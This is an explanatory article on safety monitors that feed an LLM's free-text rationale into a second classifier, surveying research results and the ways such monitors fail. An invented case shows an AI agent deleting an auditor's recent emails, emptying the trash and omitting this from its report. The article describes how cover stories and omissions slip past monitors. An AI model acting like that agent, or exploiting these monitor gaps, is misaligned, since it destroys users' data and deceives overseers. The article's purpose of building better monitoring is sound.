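# Free-text model rationales as inputs to safety classifiers

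## What the design is and what it is compared with

A safety monitor is software that examines how people use an AI system, or what an AI agent does on their behalf, and raises an alarm when something looks harmful. Most monitors are classifiers that take in a text and output a risk score. One design splits this job between two models. A large language model, the writer model, reads the monitored conversation or agent record and writes a rationale, which gives its judgment and reasons in ordinary prose. A second and usually much smaller system, the downstream classifier, converts the rationale into numbers and computes the risk score from them.

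The monitored text is x, the rationale is r, and the truth about the case is y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The writer model produces r from x, with no other information about the case. The downstream classifier computes a score from the rationale alone, s = f(r), or from both texts, s = f(x, r), and raises an alarm when s passes a threshold. A rationale often ends in a verdict, the writer model's own conclusion that the case is harmful or harmless. The downstream classifier uses this verdict only as evidence. It has learned from labelled examples how much weight to give rationales, and it can give a low score to a conversation that the writer model called harmful.

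### One conversation through both stages

In an invented case, a user asks a general-purpose assistant how location sharing works on a certain phone. He then asks whether the phone's owner is notified when sharing starts, and then how to turn the notification off. In his last message, he mentions that "she" changed her passcode when she moved out, and asks what passcodes people tend to choose. Thousands of harmless users ask questions much like the first two.

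The writer model reads all four messages and writes something like this: "The phone belongs to someone else, who has recently moved out and changed her passcode, so she has probably not agreed to be tracked. Suppressing the notice suggests covert tracking. A parent setting up a child's phone might ask similar questions, but the move and the new passcode don't fit that explanation well. The conversation is harmful." The downstream classifier converts the conversation and the rationale into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) and returns a score of 0.91. Because this is above the threshold of 0.80, the conversation goes to a human reviewer.

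Suppose a woman finds a tracking tag in her own bag and asks how such tags avoid detection. Because of the word "avoid", the writer model might well end its rationale with "harmful", even though the rationale also mentions her bag and her fear of being followed. A downstream classifier could still return 0.30 if its training data included enough similar cases. Experiments would be needed to show whether real classifiers make such corrections often enough to matter.

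### Where the idea comes from

Researchers used rationales to help classifiers well before language models could write them. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. One annotator highlighted the phrases that justified each label in 1,800 reviews, eight or nine per review. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They used the highlights only in training, and at test time the classifier received only the review text. The highlights were also a poor substitute for the full text, since a classifier trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed.

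*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani and colleagues, 2019) used explanations at prediction time rather than only in training. A language model wrote an explanation for each multiple-choice question, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, picked the answer using both. Accuracy on the development set rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. It reached about 90% when the explanations came from people who already knew the right answer. This was an early warning of label leakage, in which the rationale gives the classifier information about the correct answer that won't be available in use.

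Larger models could then write explanations on request, with no special training. In *Harnessing Explanations*, He, Bresson and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to name the likely subject categories of scientific papers and explain its choices. GPT-3.5's answers were right 73.5% of the time on their main dataset, compared with 76.6% for the best specialised system. The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 129 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3.5's size, to turn the explanations into features for a network that also used the citations between papers. The combination beat every earlier system on that dataset. *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for fake-news detection, where GPT-3.5's verdicts were worse than a fine-tuned BERT's but its rationales were still useful to a small model.

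### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day, of which 200 are harmful. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.8% of the time, so accuracy says almost nothing about it. Four other measures do the work:

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one.
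- Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be harmful cases.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are. Papers usually multiply it by 100.

In a set of 100,000 conversations, 200 of them harmful, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 160 harmful conversations and raises 998 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 160 out of 1,158, or about 14%, and its F1 is 24. On a test set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless conversations, the same monitor raises two false alarms, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 88. Published F1 scores come from test sets with a far higher share of harmful cases than ordinary traffic. They are useful for comparing methods on the same test, but operators cannot use them to estimate the daily number of false alarms.

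### The alternatives

The alternative that needs the least compute is a classifier on x alone. Until recently that meant a small model fine-tuned on labelled text, but a newer kind, the probe, reads the internal activations of a larger model as it processes the text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 on three benchmarks for probes with 12.6 million parameters on top of an unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes SIREN, which uses all the model's layers instead of only the last and can score a text while a model is still generating it. Probes are a difficult competitor for the two-stage design because they use some of the information a language model has computed about a text without needing it to generate a rationale.

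Another option is to use the language model's verdict as the final decision. The 2025 paper *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* includes an analyser of this type. A language model reads the whole conversation, infers the user's intent, justifies its conclusion, and refuses the request if it finds malice. It votes several times, and if neither answer leads by at least two votes, it considers the query again in another round, with the competing rationales included. The model writes rationales here too, but no second system learns from labelled cases how to interpret them.

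A reasoning guard model is a single network trained both to write the reasoning and to make the decision. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples, each with a user's prompt, a model's response and the correct labels, and had it write out the steps leading to those labels. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce such reasoning followed by a decision. Next, they selected cases that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and trained it to prefer the right attempts, with extra weight on the cases it missed most. Across 13 benchmarks for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 84.09, compared with 81.96 for WildGuard (a guard model that outputs only labels), 78.62 for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and 63.25 for Meta's LLaMA Guard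 3.

It is less clear how much of that comes from the reasoning. Training on reasoning gains 4 to 8 points, depending on model size, over training only on labels from one of the source datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on those labels reached 78.89. A model of the same size trained only on labels from the full mix of datasets averaged 67.48, which would put the gain from reasoning at about 16 points, but its lower score suggests that it probably trained badly. Training on reasoning also increases the output from 17 to 260 tokens (word fragments) per query, and the time from 14 to 36 milliseconds.

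GuardReasoner is a single model to train and run, and its decision can draw on all the text in its context. However, it has no separate component that can learn when to give the rationales less weight. Changing the policy also means retraining the whole guard, whereas the two-stage design might need only a new downstream classifier.

*Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) compares three of the four options. GPT-3.5 writes the rationale by listing the passages and words in a social-media post that promote hatred, which is less informative than a judgment of intent. The downstream classifier receives the post and the list. The figures below are accuracies in per cent. The last column, calculated from the proportion of each label in the dataset, is the accuracy of always choosing the more common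 label.

| Dataset | Classifier on the post alone (HateBERT) | GPT-3.5's own verdict | Post and rationale | Commoner label every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAB | 96 | 85.4 | 96.3 | 83.7 |
| YouTube | 71 | 58.3 | 70 | 66.4 |
| Reddit | 94 | 65.1 | 94.5 | 71.6 |
| Twitter | 56 | 60.1 | 64 | 62.4 |
| Implicit hate | 78 | 65.7 | 78 | 65.2 |

The combination beats GPT-3.5's verdict on every dataset, by 4 to 29 points. It scores about the same as the classifier given only the post, except on Twitter, where it gains eight points. That gain may come more from a weak baseline than from the rationales, because HateBERT alone scored lower on Twitter than it would have by giving every post the same label (if the test posts have the same mix as the whole dataset). GPT-3.5 is also very old by late-2026 standards, and a current model's own verdict would presumably be harder to beat.

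In the monitoring of AI systems, the most similar system is *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which scores from r alone. It uses two 8-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned to list what could follow if an assistant complied with a prompt: who might gain or suffer, through which actions and effects, and how likely, severe and immediate each effect would be. This list is a structured rationale, not free prose. A separate formula with 28 weights, fitted on 500 labelled prompts, adds up the entries into a harm score and does not take the prompt itself as input. Average F1 over six public test sets was 81.2, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4's own verdict and 71.7 for WildGuard.

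SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard is less reliable than it looks because it comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench. That benchmark supplies more than half of the test prompts and contains only unsafe ones, so a system that flagged everything would score 100 on it. On WildGuard's own test set, which includes harmless prompts, WildGuard was slightly ahead on plain prompts (91.7 to 90.9) and clearly ahead on adversarial ones (85.5 to 79.6). SafetyAnalyst was also slow, taking 6.12 seconds per prompt against WildGuard's 0.22. Handling 100,000 prompts a day would take about seven high-end processors running around the clock, while WildGuard would need one for about six hours.

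### Why a text derived from x can help

It is not obvious that r should help at all. The writer model sees only x, so r contains no new observation of the case. Information theory makes the point precisely with the data processing inequality,

$$I(r; y) \le I(x; y),$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing x can lose information about y but cannot add any. (The inequality assumes that the writer model has not seen the label. If it has, r can carry y directly, and the result is leakage.)

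But mutual information presumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle an encrypted message contains everything that the plain text does, yet any practical reader predicts far more from the plain text. Their alternative measure begins by fixing a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about y, given x, is the average loss of the best predictor in that family:

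$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is how much access to x lowers this loss. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation, such as decryption. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) builds on the same definition. For a two-stage monitor, V is the set of downstream classifiers that the builder could train, and r can add at most H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R).

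Some of that gain can come from background knowledge. The writer model has learned that phones warn their owners about location sharing and why someone might want to silence the warning, while a small classifier may never have been trained on the subject. Some can come from inference, such as connecting the passcode in the last message with the notice in the third. The rest comes from the similar wording of the rationales. Conversations about phones, bank accounts and door locks share few words, but their rationales may all contain some version of "without the owner's consent", and a small classifier can learn that phrase from a few examples. SafetyAnalyst is an extreme case, with rationales so regular that 28 weights are enough to score them.

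Because the gain from adding r is relative to V, it shrinks as the classifier on x alone gets stronger, and it would vanish for an unlimited one. A large improvement over BERT is therefore weak evidence of an improvement over a good probe. Adding r can also make the classifier worse. In theory the best predictor in V can always ignore r, but a real classifier learns from limited data and may come to rely on a writer model that is sometimes wrong, in which case both stages miss the same cases (shared error). If the score depends on r alone, the classifier also can't use any information the writer model left out.

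Rationales are usually tested by how much better a model predicts the label from the input x and the rationale r than from x alone. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) point out in *REV* that a rationale can pass this test while being vacuous, by which they mean that it merely restates the input and the label as a sentence. If the question is where mushrooms keep fresh, the vacuous rationale is "mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator". The equivalent in monitoring would be "this conversation is harmful because the user is asking for harmful help". Such a sentence may well improve detection, because the writer model's verdict is itself informative, but the builder could then pass on the verdict as a single number without having to generate and encode the prose.

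## Deciding what the first model reads and writes

A rationale contains more information than a bare verdict only if the builder has the writer model read enough of the record and requires it to write something specific about what it read.

### How much of the record to read

The smallest unit is a single message. It takes little compute to process, and the monitor can score it before the assistant answers. In the phone-tracking conversation above, however, the first two questions seem suspicious only in light of the later messages. A writer model that rereads the whole conversation after each message would detect this, but over 20 messages of equal length it would process 210 messages' worth of text instead of 20, unless it can store its earlier computations.

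Some harm can't be detected even by reading a whole conversation. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give an example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a post Anthropic published in February 2025. A user asks the company's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks.

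In their system, a model first compresses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens about the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, and the model then summarises them again, usually for one user at a time. The resulting report breaks down the kinds of use, discusses possible harms, and cites representative interactions for a human reviewer to check.

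The summariser also assigns a harm tier, following definitions and examples in its prompt, and Anthropic uses the tier to decide what reviewers should read. No separately trained classifier reads the summaries, although a builder could train one on them, using the reviewers' decisions as labels. An open-ended prompt also helped the system flag attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover.

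Anthropic staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. At that rate, a report on 300 interactions would include about six whose summaries left out something important. The reports are harder to check. Reviewers read each report first, and read the interactions only if they agreed that the report pointed to a violation. This exposes false alarms, but provides little evidence about harmful users whose reports look innocent.

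When the monitored system is an AI agent, the writer model can also read the reasoning the agent writes before acting, which may reveal a plan before any action does. Builders can't count on keeping this access. In the UK AI Security Institute report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues consider how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Builders therefore need to test any monitor that uses an agent's reasoning without it as well.

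Another possible input is a translation of the agent's internal activity into text. A model's activations are numbers, so a second trained model has to translate them. In December 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread announced Activation Oracles, language models the company had trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and a writer model that sees only the translation can't check it, so it is safer to supply the agent's actions as well.

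### What to ask for

The simplest approach is to ask the first model for one sentence on what the user is trying to achieve. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such sentences makes a safety model more accurate. They trained a single model to write the intent and then the label, rather than using a two-stage pipeline, but their results give some idea of how useful an intent statement is.

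The researchers selected 1,275 difficult prompts, which an ensemble of classifiers had rated between 0.35 and 0.65 for probability of harm. Annotators wrote the user's intent in one sentence and labelled each prompt as harmful or harmless. They agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people's descriptions of the intent behind the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.50 between a person's description and one from Llama-3.1-8B. So an untrained writer model may well misread the user's goal in hard cases.

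They then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of the same Llama model, each of which wrote some reasoning, an intent and a label. The first version received a reward for the right label in the right format. The second version's reward also depended on the length of the intent, to discourage unusually long or short ones, and on whether a judge model rated the intent as matching the human one. The researchers multiplied these factors together, so a wrong label still received no reward. Average F1 over five benchmarks of single prompts was 0.818 with the label reward and 0.836 with the intent reward, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4 without extra training.

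The gain of 0.018 is small and uneven. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, but fell from 0.833 to 0.808 on AEGIS 2.0. The confidence intervals for the two averages overlap slightly, and they probably don't account for chance variation in training. With a different training method, average F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across ten versions of the training data. Both versions of the model wrote an intent, so the comparison measures only the value of rewarding accurate intents, not how much the model gained from writing one at all.

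The errors of a simpler version, which had only learned to imitate the annotators, matter more for a two-stage design. On WildGuardTest, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it called safe, often because the intent it wrote repeated the prompt's cover story. A downstream classifier that reads only this intent can't correct the error, because the intent leaves out the evidence against the cover story. On ToxicChat, the model sometimes described a harmless intent correctly but still called the prompt harmful because of alarming keywords. A downstream classifier could classify these prompts correctly from the same description.

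Extracting phrases keeps the rationale closer to the monitored text. SHIELD, the hate-speech system of Nirmal and colleagues, prompts GPT-3.5 to make separate lists of derogatory language, swear words and passages that promote hatred, or to give what is in effect a verdict, "non-hateful", if it finds none. The extracted words matched human annotators' highlights fairly well. The two sets shared 60% of their combined words, and one set almost always contained the other.

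Even a well-matched list can lose the meaning of a post. GPT-3.5 extracted "the black muslims" from a tweet that demanded to see them, then listed "black" and "muslims" separately. The list doesn't show what the tweet said about them, and a classifier trained on such lists could learn to treat the names of groups as signs of hatred. SHIELD's only clear gain over using the post alone was on Twitter, and it disappeared when Nirmal and colleagues encoded the lists with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

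Hashir (2025) reports larger gains in *TARGE*, which uses nearly the same design, with Mistral-7B extracting the phrases. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 91.3% on GAB and from 52.3% to 62.8% on Twitter. On ETHOS, it was about seven points above an earlier published result, but the test set had only about 125 comments, so the difference is eight or nine comments. TARGE also tries to remove invented phrases by prompting Mistral again until its list is close enough to the human annotators' highlights. This step can't run on new posts, which have no human highlights, so the reported gains may not carry over to them if the test posts went through it. Extraction also requires a writer model that will repeat hateful text without refusing or softening it.

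A builder can instead ask the first model a fixed set of questions, so that every rationale covers the same topics. SafetyAnalyst, for example, lists actions, their effects and the people affected, while Hu and colleagues' fake-news detector used separate rationales about a claim's wording and its fit with common sense. The hard part is finding questions that models answer consistently.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models answered six yes-or-no questions about an assistant's responses and gave a one-line reason for each answer. The table shows the models' agreement on the English responses as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

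| Question about the response | Regulated advice and automated decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The models agreed about the safety of responses on matters such as financial advice no more than expected by chance, partly because they applied different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o-Mini, which had written the responses, gave all of them the same safety verdict in all six languages. A downstream classifier can learn to adjust for a writer model that is consistently strict, but it can't learn anything from a verdict that never changes.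 The study had no ground-truth labels, so it can't show which model was right.

In a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments, the researchers found several that mentioned a safety violation under helpfulness or warnings but still called the response safe. A downstream classifier could therefore use information in the reasons that the verdict leaves out. The model was better at identifying what a response contained than what it lacked. It often missed that predictions about credit scores or visa extensions had no disclaimer, even though one of its six questions was about warnings.

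The writer model can also write explanations for both verdicts. *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes L-Defense, a system that does this for claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. L-Defense selects ten sentences supporting each claim and ten opposing it from related reports. It then prompts a language model twice, once to explain why the claim is true and once to explain why it is false. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reads the claim with both explanations and classifies it as true, false or half true. The researchers expected the model to write a more solid explanation for the side with better evidence. Because the model is asked to explain both sides of every claim, the prompts don't reveal the correct verdict.

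With LLaMA-2-7B as the writer model, L-Defense reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the three labels) of 60.1. The score fell to 51.8 when RoBERTa read the extracted sentences instead of the explanations, so the explanations helped. It was 56.0 when the writer model received the evidence but no side to argue for. With 200 test claims, that four-point difference is about eight claims, which is weak evidence for assigning sides. Replacing the trained second stage with ChatGPT lowered the score far more, to 29.7. In monitoring there are usually no outside reports, so both arguments would have to come from the same record and might differ less in strength.

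### Whether the reasons support the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the features of the input that led to the verdict. A model can also write a plausible justification for a verdict it reached on other grounds, which is called rationalization. An unfaithful rationale may still help a downstream classifier, because the classifier's task is to predict the truth about the case, not to explain the writer model. But if the writer model chooses its reasons to fit its verdict, they will tend to mislead the classifier in exactly the cases where the verdict is wrong, and the classifier will have little information to correct the error.

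In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for rationalization by having five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters choose the better of two summaries of a document and explain their choice. They changed only labels that should have made no difference, such as those marking a summary as written by a language model. In most experiments the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. When the labels did not change the verdict, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations still leaned towards what the labels suggested, as did 25–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most about 10% of the other three models'. The paper also reports that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is hard to believe as stated because it would mean strongly negative cosine similarities, which are rare between two texts on the same subject.

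Making the judge collect evidence first reduced the problem. In the Proof-Before-Preference protocol, the judge writes notes with quotations, which it can't change afterwards, then scores the summaries from the notes and gives a verdict. In one experiment, the researchers showed swapped labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict straight away changed it 76–85% of the time, compared with 5–22% under the protocol. Some of this stability comes from ties, which judges declared for 82–94% of equivalent pairs under the protocol but almost never when they gave a verdict straight away. Telling judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding hardly helped, and it made them easier to sway with padding or a confident tone.

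These results come from small models on one task, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Still, it takes little effort to ask a writer model to quote evidence first and give its verdict last. If the verdict goes in a separate field, the builder can also train the downstream classifier with and without it.

Builders can also test a rationale one step at a time. For *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) split rationales about possible misinformation into steps and measured how much a language model's confidence in the verdict depended on each:

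$$\Delta_l = \log P(\hat{y} \mid x, E) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid x, E_{\setminus l})$$

E is the whole rationale, E without l is the rationale with step l removed, and ŷ is the verdict. A positive value means that the step supports the verdict. In rationales with correct verdicts, about 43% of steps had a negative value. But most values were close to zero, and steps with no real effect would come out negative about half the time through noise, so the result is better evidence of padding than of bad reasoning. The same caution applies to rationales with wrong verdicts, where about 42% of steps pointed towards the right answer, which could otherwise give a downstream classifier grounds to overrule the writer model.

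In this paper, a rationale counts as sufficient if its few strongest steps support the verdict about as well as the whole rationale does. Only 12.9% of the correct rationales passed with four steps or fewer, but the test is stricter than that definition suggests. It requires the log probability from the selected steps to be at least 99% of the original. Because log probabilities are negative, 99% of the original is a slightly higher value, so the selected steps must support the verdict slightly better than the full rationale does.

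Long rationales can make the verdict worse. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b wrote more steps than models of similar size without extended reasoning, and it labelled more claims fake, apparently because a single suspicious step was enough to change the verdict. A writer model that checks every conversation against a long list of possible harms could raise false alarms in the same way. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 200,000 rationales chosen for necessity and sufficiency averaged 83.1% accuracy on four test sets, compared with 75.8% after training on all 598,000 rationales that had correct verdicts. In both cases the same model writes the rationale and gives the verdict, but the deletion test also suits a two-stage monitor. The builder can remove one sentence at a time, check the downstream classifier's score, and drop any question whose answers never change it.

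### One agent record in three formats

In another invented case, a user asks an AI agent with access to her company mailbox to delete old invoices and free up space. The agent searches for "invoice" and deletes 340 messages, including twelve that the company's auditor sent last week. It then empties the trash and reports that it has deleted the old invoices.

| Format | What the writer model might write |
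|---|---|
| Statement of intent | "The agent is trying to free up space by deleting old invoices, as the user asked." |
| Extracted phrases | "twelve that the company's auditor sent"; "last week"; "empties the trash" |
| A case for each side | "Harmful: the user asked for old invoices, but the agent permanently deleted recent messages from an auditor and left this out of its report. Harmless: the messages contained the word 'invoice', so a crude search would catch them, and emptying the trash frees up space." |

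The statement of intent gives the task's purpose in words that would fit thousands of similar tasks, so a small classifier can learn from it easily. The statement may be entirely true, but it omits the auditor's messages, and without them the task would look like a routine clean-up to a classifier that read only the statement.

The extracted phrases preserve the facts that the intent statement dropped, and a reviewer can find each of them in the record. But they lose the connection between those facts. "Last week" is alarming only because the user asked for *old* invoices, and that instruction is not on the list. The agent's failure to mention the auditor is also missing, because an omission leaves no phrase to extract.

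The two-sided rationale keeps both the omission and the innocent explanation, but it takes the most text and leaves out the writer model's opinion about which side is more likely. The downstream classifier has to learn to judge that from labelled examples. A capable model could probably write a fluent argument for harm about many ordinary clean-ups, so the training data would need enough of these clean-ups for the classifier to tell a strong argument from one that is only well written.

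## Encoding the rationale and combining it with the original input

The builder has to choose an encoder for the rationale and a way to combine its embedding with the writer model's verdict and the original conversation. Options for combining them range from a weighted sum, which can take less than a minute to fit, to networks that learn how much weight to give the rationale in each case.

### A weighted sum of the embedding and the score

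Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, worked on judges, language models that grade other models' answers. A judge writes a rationale and then a score, and the score often disagrees with human ratings. The researchers left the judge unchanged and fitted a linear model to its output:

$$f(e, b) = (\varphi(e),\, b) \cdot \theta + c$$

e is the rationale (r in the earlier notation), φ(e) is its embedding, and b is the judge's score. The embedding consists of 4,096 numbers from the judge's final layer, and appending b makes 4,097. θ contains one weight for each number, the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results, and c is a constant. Fitting adjusts θ and c to bring f close to the human ratings, with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to keep the model from memorising its training examples.

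If θ is (0, …, 0, 1) and c is 0, the embedding drops out and f(e, b) = b, the original judge. The best possible weights therefore can't do worse than the judge. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the fitted weights approach this optimum as the training data grows, if there is no penalty. But their experiments used a penalty, and three of the four datasets had fewer training examples than there were weights, so the proof gives little assurance at that scale.

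For choices between two options, they use a logistic version. Adapted to monitoring, with p as the writer model's probability that the conversation is harmful, it becomes

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\!\left(\left(\varphi(e),\, \log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right) \cdot \theta + c\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The same weights as before return p unchanged. If the writer model gives a 0.90 probability of harm in the case of the woman who found a tracking tag in her own bag, the log term is 2.20. If similar rationales in the training data mostly belonged to harmless cases, the embedding might contribute −3.04, which would make the sum −0.84 and the score 0.30.

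The experiments used two judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned for grading. They used four datasets. Summarize from Feedback contains human ratings of summaries, and HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of assistants' answers. Offset Bias and Nectar contain pairs of answers. In Offset Bias, one answer in each pair is fluent but has a planted error, while Nectar's pairs come from rankings by GPT-4. The main results use a tenth of each training set (680 to 8,390 examples).

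On the summaries, Prometheus's mean squared error fell from 6.35 to 2.63, but about nine-tenths of this improvement came from correcting the overall level and spread of the scores, which didn't require the rationale. The reported correlations imply that giving every summary the average human rating would have produced an error of at most about 2.9, because a predictor whose correlation with the ratings is ρ has an error of at least 1 − ρ² times their variance, and ρ was 0.32 here.

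A monitor that only compares scores with a threshold gains nothing from that correction, because moving the threshold has the same effect. It needs harmful cases to score higher than harmless ones. The paper doesn't include a regression on the score alone, but its correlations largely show what the embedding adds. Multiplying the score b by a positive weight and adding a constant can't change its correlation with human ratings, so any change must come from the embedding. On the summaries, the correlation rose from 0.317 to 0.323 for Prometheus and fell from 0.277 to 0.225 for Llama. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.197 to 0.295 for Prometheus and from 0.223 to 0.290 for Llama.

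Results on the pairs were equally mixed. On Offset Bias, the best version of the method embeds a separate rationale for each answer and uses the difference between the two embeddings. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 78.3% with Prometheus and from 61.5% to 80.0% with Llama, about level with an unadjusted 70-billion-parameter judge (80.2%). On Nectar, the same version scored 71.1% with Prometheus, compared with 70.7% for the best unadjusted judge, and did worse with Llama (63.5% to 71.0%). The planted errors in Offset Bias may have left similar traces in many rationales, which would make them easier to learn than natural errors. The same could happen in monitoring if a builder trains on artificial incidents.

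Sahoo and colleagues also removed random parts of the embedding, and performance fell as they removed more. However, this test probably exaggerates the embedding's value. With 87.5% of the embedding removed, Prometheus's error on the summaries was 3.53, worse than if every summary had been given the average rating, and its accuracy on Offset Bias was 57.4%, lower than the unadjusted judge's. The classifier still had the judge's score, so a well-fitted classifier would have avoided both results.

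A separate model can encode the judge's rationale. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose encoder, did about as well on the ratings as Prometheus embeddings compressed to the same 384 dimensions, and somewhat worse on the pairs. A builder can therefore use a model that returns only text to write the rationale, although the logistic version also needs a probability or a numerical score.

Fitting took about 1 to 36 minutes of processor time, compared with 14 to 277 minutes for fine-tuning the judge. At prediction time, encoding the rationale and computing the sum added a quarter to a third to the time the judge took to write the rationale. The best versions beat the unadjusted judges with as few as 68 examples on Offset Bias and 86 on the summaries. With more data, fine-tuning often performed better, as expected, since it adjusts billions of weights instead of a few thousand. The journal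 version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026), compares the method with TRACT, a fine-tuning technique for judges that output numbers, and reports that the two are competitive.

Monitoring models have a bias that a fitted constant can remove. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent records from 1 to 10, and some were consistently harsher than others. A builder who replaces the writer model will therefore probably have to refit at least c, even if the new model's rationales are better.

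### Learning when to trust the rationale

A weighted sum can also include the original conversation by appending its embedding to the list. However, the weights on the rationale stay the same whatever the conversation is about. Such a model can learn that the writer model reports harm too often in general, but not that it does so mainly in conversations about self-defence, unless the wording of the rationale reveals the subject.

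Hu and colleagues designed ARG (adaptive rationale guidance), a fake-news detector presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, to adjust the rationale's weight for each case. They had tested GPT-3.5 with four kinds of prompt on Chinese posts from Weibo and English articles from the GossipCop dataset. Its best macro-F1 was 0.725 in Chinese and 0.702 in English, compared with 0.753 and 0.765 for a fine-tuned BERT.

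Hu and colleagues then combined three verdicts: BERT's, GPT-3.5's after analysing the writing style, and GPT-3.5's after checking the story against common sense. A majority vote scored 0.735 and 0.724, lower than BERT alone. A perfect chooser, which picks a correct verdict whenever at least one of the three is correct, would score 0.908 and 0.878. These scores are weak evidence of how much a better combination could gain, although Hu and colleagues took them as a sign of it. BERT was right on about 75% of the Chinese posts, so even if two coin tosses replaced GPT-3.5's verdicts, a perfect chooser would be right on about 94%.

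ARG processes each post in four steps:

1. One BERT encodes the post, and a second BERT encodes GPT-3.5's two rationales, one on style and one on common sense. Each text becomes a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word.
2. Cross-attention compares every word of the post with every word of a rationale. For each word in one text, the network computes a weighted average of the vectors in the other text, with the most weight on the words that match it best. If a rationale mentions an "extremely urgent" tone, for example, the network can connect this to the urgent wording in the post.
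3. A small network assigns each rationale a weight between more and less useful, and multiplies that rationale's features by it.
4. A final classifier receives a weighted sum of the post's features and both sets of rationale features.

Two extra training tasks support these steps. In the first, the network predicts GPT-3.5's verdict from the rationale, which trains the encoder to capture what the rationale implies. In the second, it predicts whether that verdict was correct, which trains it to recognize when a rationale is reliable. The second task treats every rationale with a wrong verdict as useless, even if it mentions the fact that should have led to the right one.

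The table gives macro-F1 for ARG and for simpler versions of it.

| System | Text needed at prediction time | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Post | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| Features of both texts joined end to end (concatenation) | Post and rationales | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG without the two extra tasks | Post and rationales | 0.769 | 0.780 |
| ARG without predicting the verdict | Post and rationales | 0.773 | 0.786 |
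| ARG without judging usefulness | Post and rationales | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| Full ARG | Post and rationales | 0.784 | 0.790 |

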